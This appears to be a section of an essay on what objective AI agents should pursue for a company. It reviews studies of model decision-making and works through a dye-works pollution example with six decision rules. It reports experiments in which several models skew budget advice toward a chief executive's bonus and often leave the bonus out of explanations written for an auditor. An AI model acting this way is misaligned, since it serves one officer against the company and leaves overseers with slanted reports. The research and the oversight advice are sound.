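A company that can't state its objective might hope the agent can infer it from the company's past decisions. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) developed a way to check whether a model decides as an organization has in the past. They statistically estimated how much weight the organization had given to each feature of its past cases, and did the same for the model's decisions on those cases. They scored the match between the two sets of weights from −1, for opposite weights, to 1, for the same relative weights.

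Weller and Barkett began with 1,000 rulings by the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial. Without guidance, ten models' scores for matching the court's weights ranged from −0.21, for GPT-5.4-nano, to 0.84, for GPT-5.4-mini. Models whose weights were closer to the court's also predicted its rulings better, with a correlation of 0.85 across the ten models and three kinds of prompt. GPT-5.4-mini had also coded the features of the cases, which may have helped its score. When the researchers described the court's past weights to the models, some that had matched badly improved a great deal.

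The method worked much less well on 1,000 old German decisions about consumer credit. Five models identified good and bad risks with 44 to 54 percent accuracy on a sample where guessing would give 50, while a simple statistical formula reached 71.5 percent. The correlation between matching the lender's weights and being accurate was 0.77, but it fell to 0.36 when one model was excluded. Weller and Barkett's abstract on the conference's website gives a correlation of only 0.15. On any of these figures, a good match with the lender's weights was not a reliable sign of accuracy.

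Models with similar accuracy could also follow very different policies. DeepSeek-v3.2 rated 5.5 percent of applicants as good risks and GPT-5.4-mini rated 68 percent as good, yet their accuracy differed by only about four points. A bank that checked only accuracy would have missed this difference, which mattered to most of its applicants.

The lender had given some weight to applicants' sex and marital status and to whether they were foreign workers. When Weller and Barkett described the lender's weights to the models, the models relied more on legitimate factors, such as the length of the loan, but no more on these personal ones. That result is welcome if the lender's old practice was discriminatory. Weller and Barkett can't tell whether the models' safety training caused this result or the models are bad at adopting an unfamiliar policy.

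A company's past decisions include mistakes and oversights. If the dye works has used the dirty process for ten years because nobody thought about the river, an agent that learns from those years will give the river no weight, even though the board never decided that the river didn't matter.

### Advice that depends on who receives it

An agent may also confuse the company's interest with that of the person it reports to. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) tested eight models from eight developers for this in April 2026. Each model advised a fictional company on how much to spend on a research programme or a marketing campaign. Cutting the spending would raise this year's operating income (the profit from ordinary business) but could cost the company later. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million.

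In half the trials the forecast was $9.84 million, so he would get the bonus anyway. In the other half it was $9.77 million, so he needed a cut to get it. By changing two sentences of the prompt, So and Imas also varied whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. They instructed all the models to be objective and to consider long-term value.

When the bonus was at stake, models that reported to the chief executive increased their recommended cut by 8.1 percent of the budget, compared with 3.5 percent for those that reported to the board and 4.3 percent for those that reported to the auditor. So the models responded to the shortfall whoever they reported to, but not when the decision was about equipment whose cost wouldn't affect operating income. When the bonus was at stake, 41 percent of the explanations they wrote for the auditor mentioned it.

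The 3.8-point difference between reporting to the chief executive and reporting to the auditor is weak evidence by itself, since it could well be chance (p = 0.065, one-sided). A follow-up with four models is more convincing. All four reported to the chief executive, but the bonus went either to him or to another executive. The recommended cut rose by 12.2 points when the bonus was his and by 4.2 points when it was the other executive's.

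In another follow-up, So and Imas told the models how much future value the cut would destroy. The gap between models that reported to the chief executive and models that reported to the auditor grew to 7.8 points. Almost all of it arose because the models that reported to the auditor became more reluctant to cut when the bonus was at stake, not because the others cut more. So and Imas had left out one model after seeing that its results showed the opposite pattern, and including it reduces the gap to 4.2 points.

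Five of the eight models in the main test clearly recommended larger cuts when their chief executive's bonus was at stake, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and o4-mini did not. Several of the eight were small or old by April 2026, and the experiment doesn't show how the strongest current models would behave.

An agent that hears from several officers can still end up serving one of them. Dai, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be CEOs?*, had five models play a chief executive who had to move money between business units. The heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing gave conflicting advice, and each had information the others lacked. One recurring failure was adopting a single adviser's view. Models that paid more attention to the disagreement tended to produce less decisive plans. Each model attempted each of the 13 scenarios only once, so the scores are a poor guide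 to which model is best. If the dye works' agent always sides with the head of sales, it isn't acting for the company, even if no one intended this.

### What developers tell their models about businesses

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to treat a business that deploys it much as an employee treats a manager they trust within limits. Claude should follow an unusual instruction if the business plausibly has a legitimate reason for it, but should be more cautious the more harm the instruction could do. Anthropic also recognizes that one person in an organization may have authority over a project's design and another over its budget.

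OpenAI's Model Spec sets out a chain of command in which OpenAI's own rules come first, then instructions from the developer or business that builds on the model, and then those from users. Under the versions published in 2025, the model should pursue only goals that follow from these instructions. Those versions specifically exclude earning revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself, which addresses part of Riedl and Desai's worry about an agent that favours its supplier.

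These documents mostly cover who may give orders and don't settle whether a company should maximize market value or keep a river clean. They also can't ensure that the right person gives the orders. A model's information about a business usually comes only from the instructions it receives and the files it can read. If the manager of the dye works writes those instructions, he will appear to speak for the company, whether or not the board gave him that power.

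### Six rules an agent could follow

An agent that maximizes market value has a single measure for every decision, and the board can later check how well it did. The rule also suits decisions that don't affect outsiders, such as which of two identical dyes to buy. The rule's main failure is that the agent may find profitable harms that nobody thought to forbid. Other motives, such as shame or fear of prison, usually restrain a human manager who maximizes market value, but an agent may have nothing equivalent. The better the agent is at finding ways to make money, the more the company depends on having listed every limit in advance.

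An AI agent can follow authorized officers within their authority without a theory of what a company is. Even Jensen and Meckling, who thought a firm had no objective, could accept that its owners had appointed someone to make decisions. This rule also leaves control with people the board can question and dismiss. It fails when an officer's instruction is vague, such as "get us a good result," or when the officer uses that authority for personal benefit.

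The charter and the board's policies are the closest thing to a statement from the company. On the group-agency view, the company's aims can be found in them, and they remain in force when a manager leaves. An agent can also read all of them before each decision, which few managers do. But Foster says that most firms haven't worked out what their values are, let alone written them down precisely enough for a model to apply. A policy can also stay in force after the reasons for it no longer apply. An agent that followed every rule to the letter would keep buying local indigo even if the board would have dropped the policy had anyone raised it.

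An agent that predicts how shareholders would vote could serve what they want, including their ethical concerns, in thousands of decisions too small for a ballot. This would help with Hart and Zingales's worry that few people have time to vote on everything. But the survey of American stock owners found very different median weights in two groups, so a prediction would depend heavily on which group the agent took as typical. Because no vote has taken place, shareholders can't easily correct the prediction, and the agent could use it to justify almost anything. The rule also gives shareholders power over everyday decisions that the law leaves to the board.

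An agent that weighs all stakeholders would count people who have no vote and no contract with the company. It could also gather more information about how the company affects them than a manager has time to read. But if the board doesn't decide how much weight each stakeholder gets, the model's training will determine it, and replacing one model with another could change the company's policy without anyone noticing. A general reminder isn't enough. When So and Imas told models to consider all stakeholders and not just their supervisor, the effect of the chief executive's bonus on the most responsive models fell by only about 3 percent.

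An agent can also treat the company's objective as uncertain and ask a manager. That way it doesn't have to settle a dispute that economists and lawyers haven't settled, and the decision stays with people who can be held accountable for it. But asking takes time, and a manager who receives forty requests a day will start approving them without reading them.

The two-process case shows how an agent could decide when to ask. Suppose it thinks the board either cares only about market value or counts the damage to the river in full, and let *p* be the probability that the board counts the damage in full. If it does, the dirty process is worse by $10, since its profit minus damage is $90 and not $100. If the board cares only about market value, the clean process is worse by $50. The average cost of a wrong guess is therefore

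10*p* for choosing the dirty process, and 50(1 − *p*) for choosing the clean one.

The dirty process is the better guess unless *p* is above 5/6. If *p* is 0.6, that guess costs $6 on average, so if the delay and the directors' time cost less than $6, the agent should ask. The answer is worth at most about $8.33 for one season, when *p* is 5/6, and up to ten times as much if it settles the matter for ten seasons. This calculation treats a dollar of loss as equally serious whichever objective the board has, which the board might dispute. It still explains why an agent should ask about a policy that will apply for years but not about which string to use for the parcels.

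### The six rules and the two processes

Suppose the manager has authority to choose the process, the charter permits any lawful business, and the board has never discussed the river. An agent with the same facts would act differently under each rule.

| Rule | What the agent does | What could change this |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize market value | Chooses the dirty process | Pollution would lose the works more than $50 of profit from customers |
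| Follow authorized officers | Uses the process the manager names | The manager exceeds his authority or names no process |
| Follow the charter and board policy | Finds no answer | The board adopts a policy on the river |
| Predict a shareholder vote | Probably chooses the dirty process | Holders of most shares weigh the damage at more than 5/6 of its money value |
| Weigh all stakeholders | Chooses the clean process if it counts outsiders fully | Outsiders count for less than 5/6 as much as shareholders |
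| Treat the objective as uncertain and ask | Waits for an answer | Asking costs more than a wrong guess would |

The prediction of a shareholder vote, which rests on survey figures, is the least certain entry. If many small shareholders own the dye works and vote as Hart and Zingales's later model assumes, the agent should predict a vote for the clean process.

Some of these rules can be combined because they serve different purposes. Maximizing market value, predicting a vote and weighing stakeholders are ways to rank the processes, while following officers, following policy and asking are ways to find out whose decision to carry out. An agent could follow the manager within the limits of the board's policies and ask when those policies don't cover a choice. For minor choices that harm no outsider, it could use market value without asking.

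This arrangement suits the agent's position better than any of the ranking rules. An agent that always maximized market value or total surplus would be deciding the purpose of the dye works, which neither the board nor the shareholders asked it to do. The arrangement may not protect the river, because the board may answer that it prefers the dirty process. People who think that would wrong the neighbours have a complaint against the board, and perhaps against the law, which rules about when software should obey can't resolve.

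### When the officer and the company conflict

Acting for the company usually requires the same actions as acting for the officer. When it doesn't, what the agent should do depends on the kind of conflict.

Suppose the manager tells the agent to buy overpriced dyes from his brother. No ranking of outcomes that the company could plausibly have adopted would favor this purchase, and a manager's authority doesn't ordinarily include enriching his family at the company's expense. The agent should not place the order unless it is approved by someone who knows about the relationship, has the power to approve the purchase, and has nothing to gain from it.

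Suppose the manager will receive a bonus if this year's profit reaches $140, and he orders the dirty process. He has authority to choose, and the dirty process has the higher market value, so his order may well be what the board would want. His bonus doesn't make the choice wrong, but it makes his word weaker evidence of what is good for the company. The agent should say that he stands to gain, describe the damage as well as the profit, and send the same account to the board if it can. If it conceals the bonus by giving only a general business argument, it helps the manager rather than the works.

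A manager can also exceed his authority for good reasons. Suppose the board has decided on the most profitable lawful process, and he orders the clean one because he loves the river. The agent should refer the question to the board, since it would be odd to hold him to the policy only when his motives were selfish. The directors are free to change the policy, and he may try to persuade them to.

The agent can refuse an order, explain why and refer the matter to someone senior, but developers generally don't want it to go further on its own. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude, for now, to rule out reporting misconduct to outsiders without authorization, because it doesn't yet trust Claude's judgment about when to do so. OpenAI's Model Spec similarly gives the model no general role in enforcing law or morality. The precaution is reasonable because an agent that has misread the accounts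 could do great harm by accusing an innocent manager. But it also leaves the agent able to do little about a dishonest manager who controls everything it sees and everyone it can contact.

The directors have to prevent that. They can delegate work to an agent, as they can to an employee, but they must still oversee it. Delaware's courts expect directors to make a good-faith effort to set up reports that would alert them to serious wrongdoing. If the directors don't specify the agent's objective, the business judgment rule may protect them from a lawsuit, but they will have allowed the manager's prompt or the developer's training to determine how the agent chooses between the river and the $50.

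To keep the agent working for the company, a board can write the agent's standing instructions itself, state which officers may change them, and give the agent a way to reach a director who doesn't benefit from the decision. It can also name particular conflicts of interest. In So and Imas's follow-up with four models, telling the models that the chief executive's bonus was a conflict of interest and must not influence their recommendation reduced the effect of the bonus from 9.7 points to 1.9. Only asking them to identify any conflicts before advising was less reliable.

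So and Imas also suggest a test that a company can run before it relies on an agent. The directors of the dye works could give the agent the same figures for the two processes many times, and in half of the trials make the manager's bonus depend on the choice. If the agent recommends the dirty process more often in those trials, it is serving the manager, and the directors should correct this before they let it order any dye.
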